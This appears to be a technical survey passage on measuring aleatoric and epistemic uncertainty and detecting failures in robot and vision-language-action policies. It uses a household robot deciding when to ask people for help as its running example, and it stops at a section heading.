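| Probability of left, model A | Probability of left, model B | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
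| 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both models give each side 50%, finding out which model is right would not help the robot predict the side. When one model gives the left 100% and the other gives the right 100%, finding out would remove the full bit of uncertainty. Only uncertainty from this kind of disagreement signals missing knowledge. If both models give the left 100%, every measure is zero, even if the paint is on the left.

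### From choosing training data to explaining uncertainty

In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) used this difference to choose training examples, a method they called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. They explain that a learner that requests labels wherever its predictive entropy is highest can keep returning to noisy cases. Subtracting the expected conditional entropy directs it to cases where different settings of the model are each confident but disagree. A delivery robot that requested demonstrations by predictive entropy alone would request one at every box in an open corridor. A robot that chooses questions by information gain makes the same subtraction, so it doesn't ask about movements nobody can tell apart.

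In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues called the expected conditional entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. They gave their neural network an extra random input so that one network could predict two separate peaks. One of their test problems resembles the corridor because the outcome follows one of two curves, each half the time.

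They then let the network choose its own training data in three simulated problems. Choosing by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing by predictive entropy in two of them. In the third, the two-curve problem, which is most like the corridor, the results were almost the same because both scores were high where data were scarce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the decomposition in that case.

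Without the random input, a network that outputs a single steering angle and is trained to minimise squared error learns the average of left and right, which is straight into the box. Several such networks would agree on that angle, and their agreement would look like knowledge. The decomposition works only if each model can represent both choices. It also depends on how the posterior is approximated. Depeweg and colleagues found that one setting of their method split the uncertainty much as an accurate but slow sampler did, while others, including the common variational method, did not.

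### A coin nobody has tossed

Some critics think mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a learner that knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias, from never heads to always heads, as equally likely. Its predictive entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits count as aleatoric and only 0.28, the mutual information, as epistemic. A learner that knows the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which, has 1 bit of mutual information, even though it knows far more than the first learner.

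In the corridor, a robot that has never seen anyone pass a box would therefore attribute 72% of its uncertainty to people's varied habits. If it asked only when the mutual information exceeded 0.3 bits, it would never ask. If it then watches ten people pass on the left and ten on the right, the mutual information falls to 0.03 bits and the aleatoric part rises to 0.97 bits, while the predictive entropy stays at 1 bit.

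Wimmer and colleagues judge the measures against six requirements, which they call axioms. The table lists them with the behaviour of the entropy-based measures.

| Requirement | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| No measure is negative | Yes, for discrete outcomes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the learner is sure of the probabilities | Yes |
| Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest for a uniform belief | Predictive entropy: yes, though other beliefs tie with it. Mutual information: no |
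| Spreading a belief out around the same average raises epistemic and total uncertainty | Mutual information: yes. Predictive entropy: no, it stays the same |
| Moving a belief towards even odds without changing its shape raises aleatoric and total uncertainty | Predictive entropy: yes. Expected conditional entropy: not always |
| Moving a belief without changing its shape leaves epistemic uncertainty the same | No |

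The table departs from the paper on one point. Wimmer and colleagues claim that mutual information also fails the requirement about spreading, but their example doesn't test this because the average moves from 70% to 50%. If the average stays the same, so does the predictive entropy. Spreading the belief moves probability towards more certain predictions, which lowers the expected conditional entropy, so the mutual information has to rise. Sale, Hofman and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, proved in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) that a related measure meets the requirement. With two outcomes, that measure is exactly twice the mutual information.

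An example with two models shows the failure in the last row. If they assign probabilities of 40% and 60% to "left", the mutual information is 0.03 bits. If they assign 80% and 100%, it is 0.11 bits, nearly four times as much, though the gap is still 20 points. A robot that asks for help when mutual information exceeds a threshold therefore tolerates more disagreement near even odds than near certainty.

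Researchers disagree about whether a measure should be required to give the uniform belief the highest score. A defender of mutual information can say that 0.28 bits is the right answer to a narrower question, which is how much better the learner could predict the next toss if it knew the bias. The improvement is small because most biases leave the toss hard to predict. Sale and colleagues concede that the requirement is controversial in statistics and decision theory. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) departs from it and uses an even mix of certain but opposed predictions as its reference case. All three epistemic measures compared in *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) also violate it.

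For a robot that asks for help, the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues are more worrying than the axioms. They trained image classifiers on photographs, handwritten digits and synthetic shapes, using ensembles of ten networks and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of one trained network. More training data doesn't change the noise in a dataset, but in three of four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to about three pixels by three, accuracy collapsed, but the epistemic estimate generally stayed very low.

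They also trained both methods to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons. Uncertainty rose with both methods. With the Laplace approximation, almost all of the increase was epistemic, while with the ensemble, both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty rose. The Laplace approximation also gave about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble, so a designer can't reuse a threshold tuned on one method with the other. The experiments used classifiers, not robots, and some of the expectations are debatable, such as that noisier data should raise epistemic uncertainty.

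### Variance, single options and sets of beliefs

Sale and colleagues treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question. For an option with probability p, the epistemic part is the variance of p across the models, and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p). Summing each part over the options gives its overall score. Shifting every model's probability for an option by the same amount doesn't change this epistemic score, so two models that give an option 40% and 60% score the same as two that give it 80% and 100%.

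*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes learners that replace the single belief with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that all count as plausible. The highest entropy in the set serves as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. If the set contains every mixture of the models' predictions, the measures compare as follows.

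| Belief about the probability of left | Mutual information (bits) | Variance-based epistemic score (maximum 0.5) | Highest minus lowest entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models give 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two models, certain but opposed | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible | 0.28 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Nine models give 50%, one gives 100% | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1 |

The credal measure gives complete ignorance the full bit that Wimmer and colleagues wanted. But it gives the same score when only one model out of ten disagrees, so a robot using it might ask for help because of one badly trained network. The generalised Hartley measure, which Shaker and Hüllermeier also discuss, gives that disagreement 0.5 bits, because with two options it equals the width of the range of probabilities. The variance-based score still ranks ignorance well below conflict.

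A separate uncertainty score for each option helps when some mistakes are worse than others. Sale and colleagues show a cancer patient's scan where their method gave melanoma fairly low uncertainty but lung cancer and lymphoma higher uncertainty, so a doctor could label more examples of only those two. Such scores could likewise show that a robot is unsure only about whether it may pass on the left.

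The choice of measure made little difference in detecting unfamiliar images. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and tested whether the epistemic score was higher for handwritten digits than for clothing. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, mutual information scored 0.895 and the variance-based measure 0.882. For ensembles trained on photographs, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the scores were 0.760 and 0.761.

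Variance needs more care when the output is continuous, such as a steering angle. Depeweg and colleagues describe a version that takes the variance of the models' average predictions as the epistemic part. Suppose one model gives 30 degrees left and 30 degrees right equal probability, and another gives straight ahead a probability of 1. Both models' predictions average to zero degrees, so the epistemic variance is zero, although one of the models would hit the box. The mutual information over the three directions is 1 bit, and the option-by-option variance is also positive. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) proposes scores for continuous outcomes based on the smallest regions that hold a given share of the probability. These scores satisfy a revised list of axioms that variance and differential entropy do not.

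### Starting from the decision

None of these measures accounts for whether a mistake would matter. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that the designer should first state the decision and the loss from each outcome. Uncertainty is then the loss the robot expects from its best action, so the measure depends on the task. It is entropy if the robot must state a probability for each outcome under logarithmic loss, and variance if it must guess a number under squared error.

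Let the loss in the corridor be 0 for a clean pass and 1 for driving through paint or hitting something. The table adds a third corridor, where a dog is about to run to one side at random, so nobody can predict which.

| Corridor | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | Expected loss of the best action | Value of a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides free, people use either | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
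| Wet paint on one side, robot doesn't know which | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dog runs left or right at random | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Mutual information separates the paint from the other two cases but cannot distinguish acceptable variety from dangerous noise. Expected loss can distinguish them, and minimizing it makes the robot with the dog wait, provided the loss from waiting is below 0.5. The last column is again the value of information. Under exact Bayesian updating, the expected fall in uncertainty that Bickford Smith and colleagues define is what decision theorists call the expected value of sample information. Their account requires more work from the designer, who has to write down the loss and model which outcomes people will accept.

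They also dispute the common claim that mutual information measures how much uncertainty further data would remove. It is only an estimate, and it can be far off when data are few, even in simple simulations where the model is correct. For example, the robot that has never seen anyone pass a box has a mutual information of 0.28 bits. Further observation will eventually remove its full bit of predictive entropy if everyone turns out to pass on the left, but none of it if people split evenly. BALD still chose better training data than predictive entropy in their comparisons. They suggest that BALD's score tracks what the model will learn from the next observation more closely than what it will learn from all future data.

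Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, respond to the dispute over axioms by deriving the measures from a chosen loss. They score the model's predictions against the truth and split the expected loss into epistemic, aleatoric and bias terms. With logarithmic loss, the first two are mutual information and expected conditional entropy. The bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, so the robot can't compute it without already knowing the truth. When both models are certain of the left and the paint is on the left, the other two terms are zero and the bias is infinite.

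The same derivation shows that disagreement between models is not inherently epistemic. If a designer will install one of ten networks but hasn't chosen which, the networks' disagreement is uncertainty about that choice. If the robot always runs all ten and averages their predictions, Alamri and colleagues count the disagreement as part of the combined prediction's own entropy. The total uncertainty is the same in both cases. The designer would still want to keep the disagreement separate when deciding whether the robot should ask for help, since it may indicate something a person could clear up.

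### When only the person knows the answer

An owner hands the robot a mug and says, "Put it by the machine." The kitchen has a coffee machine and a washing machine. In the training data, people who said this meant each machine half the time. Every well-trained model therefore assigns each machine a probability of 50%, so the mutual information between the destination and the model is zero, as it was for the box in the open corridor. Another thousand recordings of the same sentence would not change this. The owner knows which machine they mean, so one question would resolve the uncertainty, even though it looks like noise.

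The decomposition overlooks the owner because θ stands only for what the robot could learn from its training data. A designer can add the person's meaning, g, as a second unknown. The chain rule for entropy then gives three terms:

H(y) = E[H(y | θ, g)] + I(y; θ) + I(y; g | θ)

Here I(y; θ) is the knowledge that better training would supply, I(y; g | θ) is the uncertainty the person could clear up by explaining what they mean, and the expected conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains after both. In the order of the formula, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1 bit for the mug by the machine. They are 1, 0 and 0 bits for the box that people pass on either side, because the person has no preference to explain.

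*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that uncertainty of this sort exists in general. In its construction, a hidden variable with two equally likely values determines the outcome. More data of the kind the system meets in use never reveals the variable, but a single observation of another kind does. The paper concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how data is acquired. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the similar practical point that measuring an additional feature can reduce apparent noise. A person's answer is such a feature. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), richer models can often explain what appears as noise in simpler ones, although some randomness in physics is fundamental.

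Learning g is harder than adding it to the formula, because recordings of what people did don't show whether they would have accepted the alternative. In the recordings, half the mugs went to each machine and half the robots passed on each side of the box, so the two datasets look alike. To tell them apart, the designer needs records of people's reactions. If owners move the mug after half of the robot's guesses but never object to the side it takes around a box, the robot should ask about the machine and drive past the box without asking.

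## Estimating the uncertainty of a neural-network policy

A household robot may use a VLA to hang up a mug. The VLA's knowledge is stored in its weights, the hundreds of millions of numbers adjusted during training. If the mug has a handle unlike any in the demonstrations, the policy still outputs a movement, which may look as smooth as any other. Unlike in the coffee machine and washing machine examples, the robot has no list of hypotheses to average over. Its designer can still estimate how differently it might have moved with other weights that fit the demonstrations equally well.

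### A posterior over weights

Bayes' rule applies to weights as it does to destinations. With θ for a complete set of weights and D for the demonstrations,

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

The integral runs over every possible set of weights. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, call exact inference intractable for large pretrained models. SmolVLA, a small VLA, has 550 million weights. Even if each weight could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 550 million combinations. A sampler such as PolicyWalk avoids the integral, but it would have to score every proposed set of weights against the training data.

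Even if someone could compute this posterior, its entropy would be a poor trigger for questions. The posterior doesn't change after training, so its entropy is the same whether the camera shows a familiar mug or the strange one. The entropy also includes differences between weights that don't affect the robot's actions. For example, reordering the 1,000 units in one layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. A posterior spread evenly over all these orderings has about 8,530 bits more entropy than one confined to a single ordering, yet the robot behaves identically under both.

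The useful quantity is how much predictions of the next action differ between plausible sets of weights, given what the robot sees now. This is the mutual information between the action and the weights, the epistemic part of the predictive entropy. Engineers approximate it with a few sets of weights, or instead measure how far the robot's situation is from its training data.

### Four substitutes

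Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the same observation through the network perhaps 20 times with a different random set of units switched off each time, and take the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. The method needs no extra training, but each decision takes 20 runs instead of one, and Lee and Har point out that it doesn't transfer directly to VLAs trained without dropout.

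The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which the designer chose. Suppose one unit adds 2 centimetres to the arm's reach. Dropout switches it off 10% of the time and scales it up slightly the rest of the time to preserve the average. This unit alone gives the reach a standard deviation of 0.67 centimetres, whether the network learned the unit's weight from ten demonstrations or ten thousand.

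Deep ensembles vary all the weights. The designer trains several networks on the same demonstrations, each from different random initial weights, and measures how much their outputs differ on the current observation. To fit the data, the networks must produce similar outputs where there are many demonstrations, but their outputs for the strange handle can differ.

Five networks need about five times the training, memory and computation of one. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) reduce these requirements by fine-tuning one pretrained VLA twice, with the data in a different order each time. The two copies may share the pretrained model's errors. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) note in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* that even separately trained networks often compute similar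 functions. Such networks may therefore all agree on the same bad grasp.

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and the designer measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from it. A sharp rise means that the demonstrations determine the weights well in that direction. The method treats the posterior as a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature matrix H. If g lists how much the output changes with each weight for the current observation, the variance of the output is approximately

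σ² = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

This is large when the action depends on weights that the demonstrations barely constrain. For 550 million weights, H has about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ distinct entries, which would fill 600 petabytes at four bytes each. Designers therefore keep only parts of H, often the part for the last layer. A last-layer version ignores uncertainty in what the earlier layers extract from the image, so its estimate can be low even when those layers misread the mug's handle. The Gaussian also covers only weights near one solution, although quite different weights might fit the demonstrations and grasp the mug another way.

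Gaussian-process variance leaves the weights alone. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. The designer runs the finished policy over its training observations and stores an internal feature vector from each. When the robot meets a new situation, it computes the same kind of vector, z, and compares it with the stored ones using a kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The uncertainty is

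u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z) (K + λI)⁻¹ k(Z, z)

where Z stands for the stored vectors, K contains the kernel values between them, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. With a single stored observation and λ = 0.001, the uncertainty is 0.001 at that observation, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ.

The formula does not include actions, so it measures how close the training data lie to the current observation, regardless of what the demonstrators did there. Setting it up takes one pass over the training observations and one matrix factorisation, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. The method fails when the network gives the strange handle nearly the same features as an ordinary one, a problem researchers call feature collapse.

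### Handing over control

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses ensemble disagreement to decide who controls a robot during training. It is a form of interactive imitation learning that builds on DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot practises, an expert supplies the right action for the situations it reaches, and the robot retrains on the growing collection. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot's own action is carried out only when two conditions hold:

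‖ā − a_E‖ ≤ τ and s² ≤ χ

Here ā is the average action of the ensemble, a_E is the expert's action, s² is the variance across the ensemble, and the designer sets the limits τ and χ. If either condition fails, the expert acts. The table applies the rule to a sideways movement of the gripper, with a limit of 1 centimetre on both the difference from the expert's action and the standard deviation s.

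| Handle | Proposals of five networks (cm) | Average | Standard deviation | Expert | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 | Robot |
| Strange | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | Expert |
| Misread by all five | 8.8, 8.9, 9.0, 9.1, 9.2 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 5.0 | Expert |

With the strange handle, the average matches the expert's action by luck, and the variance condition prevents the robot from relying on it. When all five networks are wrong about the handle, only the comparison with the expert reveals the error. That comparison needs the expert's action at every step, which is realistic in training but not in a home kitchen. A robot working alone can check only the variance, so in this second case it would move 9 centimetres and miss the handle.

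### Several actions from one policy

Most recent VLAs produce movements by flow matching. The policy starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts it until it becomes a chunk, a short sequence of future actions. At each step the network outputs a velocity, v, which determines the next adjustment:

x_{s+δ} = x_s + δ v(x_s, o)

where o is the observation and s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk. SmolVLA takes ten such steps to produce 50 actions. Diffusion policies similarly turn noise into actions in stages. Different starting noise gives different actions, so a designer can draw 20 chunks and measure their spread without training anything else.

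This spread measures how much the actions vary under one fixed set of weights. If demonstrators grasped mugs by the left side of the handle half the time and the right side the other half, a well-trained policy does the same, and the spread is large even though the robot has learned both grasps. On the strange handle, the same policy might produce the same useless grasp 20 times, with no spread at all. With only one set of weights, all the entropy of the samples counts as expected conditional entropy, so the mutual information is always zero.

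The spread can still be useful for other decisions. *Look Where It Matters* (2026) draws several chunks and computes the standard deviation of the hand's position commands over the actions the robot is about to carry out. If the standard deviation is low, the robot follows the average chunk. The threshold comes from held-out data, where the standard deviation has to predict how much a cropped image would reduce the error. This decision concerns what the robot can see, and a closer look may settle it. *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) also reports a useful uncertainty signal in the velocities of a single pretrained VLA.

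Variance summarises such samples poorly when there are several good ways to act. Suppose half the samples put the hand at one point and half at another point 20 centimetres away. The standard deviation is 10 centimetres, but the entropy over 1-centimetre bins is only 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight neighbouring bins, the standard deviation is about 2.3 centimetres and the entropy is 3 bits. The second policy is more uncertain, which the entropy reflects but the standard deviation does not.

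*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a detector called FIPER. For each future step in the chunk, FIPER sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes an entropy, then adds these up into an action-chunk entropy. It pairs this with a novelty test called random network distillation, in which one network is trained on observations from successful runs to reproduce the outputs of a small network with fixed random weights. The trained network's error is large on unfamiliar observations because it was not trained on similar ones.

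FIPER sums both scores over recent decisions and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth alone should not trigger it, nor should a moment when the policy could go left or right. But FIPER can still miss failures, as each score can alone. If the policy repeats the same wrong grasp on an unfamiliar handle, the entropy stays low and FIPER raises no alarm.

Action entropy can also track missing knowledge indirectly. Keller and colleagues found that, before their robot had collected any extra demonstrations, its sampled actions spread more widely on tasks it had never seen. At that stage, the rankings of tasks by action-chunk entropy and by lack of demonstrations had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. After ten rounds of training, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was 0.21, compared with 0.82 for an ensemble score.

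### Comparing two flow policies

That ensemble score was velocity-field disagreement, the method of Römer and colleagues (2026). They give both networks of an ensemble the same observation and starting noise. One network turns the noise into an action in steps, and at each step the other computes its own velocity for the same unfinished action. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the two velocities, each weighted by s/(1 − s), where s is the fraction of the process already completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 1 halfway and 9 at the last of ten steps.

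The weighting comes from a theorem. If v₁ and v₂ are the exact velocities for two distributions of actions, then under certain smoothness conditions

D(p₁ ‖ p₂) = ∫ s/(1 − s) E‖v₁ − v₂‖² ds

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and s runs from 0 to 1. The average divergence over all pairs of networks is an upper bound on their mutual information. The bound can be loose. Two equally credible networks can have at most 1 bit of mutual information, while the divergence has no limit, so the score is better for ranking situations than for reading off a number of bits.

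Comparing velocities avoids mistaking variety in each network's actions for disagreement between the networks. If both networks grasp the mug from the left half the time and from the right otherwise, finished actions sampled independently from them will often be far apart, but their velocities are the same everywhere, so velocity-field disagreement is zero.

Römer and colleagues tested whether the score was higher on tasks where the policy fails more often. On ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a widely used simulated benchmark, the score's rank correlation with failure was between 0.44 and 0.71 for three policies. The correlation for action-chunk entropy ranged from −0.29 to 0.31, so one policy tended to succeed more often on tasks with higher entropy.

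They also used the score to decide which demonstrations to request, in a procedure called SAVE:

1. Fine-tune two copies of a pretrained policy on existing data.
2. Compute the disagreement for every available starting scene and average it for each task.
3. Pick a task at random, with a higher chance for tasks with higher average disagreement.
4. Request a demonstration from the most uncertain starting scene in that task.
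5. After several requests, fine-tune both copies on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, and repeat.

The random draw prevents one difficult task from taking up the whole budget. On a real arm that had to place a bowl, stack a bowl and put a toy brick in a drawer, SAVE averaged 47% task success after 150 demonstrations. The alternatives, including random requests, reached 22% to 39%. These figures include partial credit for completed stages. SAVE assesses a task from its opening image, and Römer and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes look simple but require difficult contact between objects.

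### Doing without the second policy

Lee and Har create variants of a policy by adding random noise to its weights. For a selected weight matrix W, a variant uses

W + (σ/√n) A Bᵀ

where n is the number of inputs to the matrix, σ sets the strength, and A and B are narrow matrices of random numbers. Because A and B have only 64 columns, they take far less memory than a full matrix of noise. Lee and Har run the original policy and four variants from the same starting noise, so only the weights differ, and compute the variance of the resulting actions. Each variant keeps its noise for a whole attempt at the task.

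The robot needs no extra training, but the designer must choose σ, the strength of the random noise. The noise ignores how tightly the demonstrations constrain each weight, whereas a posterior would allow larger changes to the weights they constrain less. In simulation, the best σ was 0.6 for π0.5, the VLA in the main tests, and 0.05 for another VLA. On a real arm running π0.5, the best σ was 0.1, and at 0.3 the score was worse than chance at telling failures from successes. Lee and Har chose the value for the real arm from 30 recorded attempts, ten of them failures, so the method still requires examples of failure.

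Keller and colleagues replace the second policy with small add-ons, called kernel-variance heads, that compute Gaussian-process variance. One head takes the final features of SmolVLA's vision-language part, averaged separately for each camera and the instruction, together with the arm's reported state. A second head takes features from the part that produces actions, just before the last of the ten flow steps. When the robot receives a new demonstration, its designer adds the observation to the stored set and refits the head. The uncertainty at that observation then drops almost to zero, so the robot doesn't request another demonstration there.

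Keller and colleagues put the heads into SAVE and compared them with the ensemble scores. After 75 requests, success was 65.7% with the vision-language head, 61.8% with the action head, 61.9% with velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% with random requests. Three repetitions are too few to rank the uncertainty scores. Part of the heads' performance may also come from avoiding repeats, since all 75 requests with each head produced new demonstrations, compared with about 69 for velocity-field disagreement and 46 for random requests.

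*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector to predict failure directly. The detector is a small network that reads the VLA's internal features and outputs a score that should rise when the robot is failing. It learns from recorded attempts labelled as successes or failures, without needing to know when each failure began. If failures on different tasks leave similar traces in the features, the detector should also work on new tasks. Collecting failed attempts is expensive and can be dangerous with a real robot. The score also predicts failure from any cause, so it doesn't show whether the policy lacks knowledge or whether a person could help.

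### Results and running costs

The table gives the main results. AUROC is the chance that a failed attempt scores higher than a successful one; random guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

| Method | Test and measure | Result | Compared with | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Five simulated and real environments; accuracy and speed of alarms | Most accurate and earliest overall | Other failure detectors | A batch of sampled chunks and a small network per decision |
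| SAFE | Unseen tasks in simulation, four policies; AUROC | 0.78 | Token entropy 0.54–0.58 (two policies only); entropy of clustered actions 0.69; best feature distance 0.74 | Under 1 ms |
| Velocity-field disagreement | A pushing task, altered LIBERO scenes and a real arm; balanced accuracy | 0.72 | Action-chunk entropy 0.61; best other detector 0.64 | 32 to 251 ms extra, with two to four networks |
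| Weight perturbation | LIBERO-PRO, 6,000 attempts with altered positions, surroundings and objects; AUROC | 0.87 | Action-chunk entropy 0.84; variance of sampled actions 0.81; random network distillation 0.74 | Five policy runs instead of one |
| Kernel-variance heads | Ten LIBERO tasks; rank correlation with task failure | 0.77 and 0.75 | Velocity-field disagreement 0.75; action-chunk entropy 0.43; token entropy −0.09 | 0.8 and 8.9 GPU-minutes for 500 scenes, against 38.8 for velocity-field disagreement |

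Figures from different rows aren't comparable, because the tests used different policies, tasks and measures. Comparisons within a row also need care. SAFE has the best average on unseen tasks, but a score based on ten sampled actions did slightly better in two of the four settings. Sampling ten actions slowed one VLA by a factor of 1.5 and another by a factor of 2.2, so such scores are hard to use on a moving robot.

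Weight perturbation predicted failure better than the variance of sampled actions in all 12 parts of LIBERO-PRO, as one would expect if uncertainty about the model matters when conditions change. But action-chunk entropy, which like that variance uses a single set of weights, had a higher AUROC than weight perturbation in six of the 12. Its average was lower mainly because it did badly in a few parts, including one where it was worse than chance. Sampling from a single set of weights cannot measure uncertainty about the model, but the resulting score can still predict failure.

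When a real robot arm that had learned to pick up a green cup was given a black one, random network distillation did best, with an AUROC of 0.95. Weight perturbation scored 0.86 and action-chunk entropy 0.72. Lee and Har suggest that unfamiliar images may coincide more closely with failure when there is a single, tightly controlled task. The test had only 50 attempts.

The computation a method adds also depends on how much of the method the designer keeps. On a real arm, Römer and colleagues found that using two networks and four of the ten flow steps added 89 milliseconds to each decision and gave a balanced accuracy of 0.73. Comparing the networks at a single step, on a single sample, reduced the added time to 32 milliseconds and the accuracy to 0.70. Using four networks raised the accuracy to 0.78 but added 251 milliseconds, making each decision take about two and a half times as long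 as with the policy alone. Keller and colleagues report a nearly 50-fold reduction in computation for their faster head, but this is relative to the full score, so it would be smaller against these cut-down versions.

The vision-language head saves more computation in training. In each round of SAVE, it added about one minute to the training of the main policy, while velocity-field disagreement added 44 minutes, including 35 for fine-tuning the second network. The gap should widen for VLAs larger than SmolVLA.

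### Task coverage, familiarity and failure

Keller and colleagues also tested a score that involves no neural network. It is based on the number of demonstrations of each task that the policy has trained on, with fewer demonstrations meaning higher uncertainty. Its rank correlation with task failure was 0.82, at least as high as that of every uncertainty score in the same test.

The result follows from how the test works. At the start, the policy had trained on three of the ten LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 70% to 88% of attempts on those three and almost always failed the other seven. Any score that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with failure, even if it gives every scene within a task the same value. Recognising which tasks the demonstrations covered is still useful, because nobody can count the demonstrations for a new instruction. But a robot that already knows how to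 hang up mugs needs a score that distinguishes the mugs it will drop from those it will hang successfully.

Keller and colleagues tested each method by handing the starting scenes it rated most uncertain to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. They scored the methods on a scale where choosing scenes at random scores 0 and the best choice in hindsight scores 1. With all tasks pooled, the two kernel heads scored 0.50 and 0.51, velocity-field disagreement 0.48 and the demonstration count 0.52, averaged over the results before and after ten rounds of extra training. When the methods had to choose among scenes of the same task, none scored above 0.11 after the ten rounds.

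There is little for them to detect in LIBERO. Its starting scenes vary only slightly within a task, and the same scene can end in success or failure depending on the policy's random starting noise. Before the extra training, reproducible differences between scenes of the same task accounted for only 3% to 7% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between tasks accounted for 71% to 76%. After ten rounds, about 44% of the variation came from differences between repeated attempts at the same scene, which a score computed before the robot moves cannot predict.

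Keller and colleagues therefore created differences within tasks by rewording instructions, dimming lights, covering objects and blacking out a camera. They trained new policies on all ten tasks and gave the stronger policy practice with these changes. The scores within tasks then rose to 0.46 for the action head and 0.40 for both the vision-language head and velocity-field disagreement. The gain from handing over depends on how well the stronger policy handles each change. With the wrist camera blacked out, the ordinary policy never succeeded and the stronger one succeeded 50% of the time, so handing over was worthwhile. A shifted workspace camera hurt both policies about equally, so handing over gained little. When something covered the target object, the stronger policy did 9 percentage points worse than the ordinary one.

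These experiments also show that an unfamiliar situation need not lead to failure. Mild image noise was detectable in the wrist camera's features but did not reduce success. Some changes that could be detected almost perfectly from the action head reduced success by less than 20 percentage points, while others made the robot fail every time. Changes to the objects' arrangement were harder to detect but reduced success by about 40 points. A robot that asked for help whenever its features looked unfamiliar would interrupt people over harmless noise and might not ask for help when a mug had been moved.

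Failure tests by Römer and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared velocity-field disagreement with two detectors that only measure how unusual an observation is. Velocity-field disagreement did not flag 81% of successful attempts, compared with only 58% and 54% for the other two detectors. The tests included scenes with fruit or a pan in the background, which can make an image unusual without interfering with the task.

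A familiar observation does not guarantee success either. The kernel variance is low at every stored observation, even if the policy never learned the movement the demonstrator made there. For the mug, a low score means that the robot has seen similar handles, but it may still be bad at grasping them.

A measure of familiarity can, however, help a robot choose what to ask. Keller and colleagues attached a separate head to each input (each camera, the instruction and the arm's reported state) before the network mixes them. Only the instruction head responded when they translated the instruction into German, and only the wrist camera's head responded when they blacked out that camera. A robot could use which head responded to decide whether to ask its owner to rephrase a request or check a lens.

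Separate heads miss unusual combinations of familiar inputs. When the instruction came from another task and named objects that were not in the scene, each input was familiar on its own, and none of the four separate heads responded. The action head, which reads the features after the network has mixed them, detected the mismatch almost perfectly. The separate heads are better at detecting other faults. When the arm reported its hand 3 centimetres from its true position, the head for the arm's state always detected the error, while the vision-language head did no better than chance. Keller and colleagues have not tested whether such signals lead to better questions. All their experiments used one VLA in simulation, and the helper was another policy that started the task from the beginning, rather than a person taking over halfway through.

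## Setting the asking threshold from observed errors

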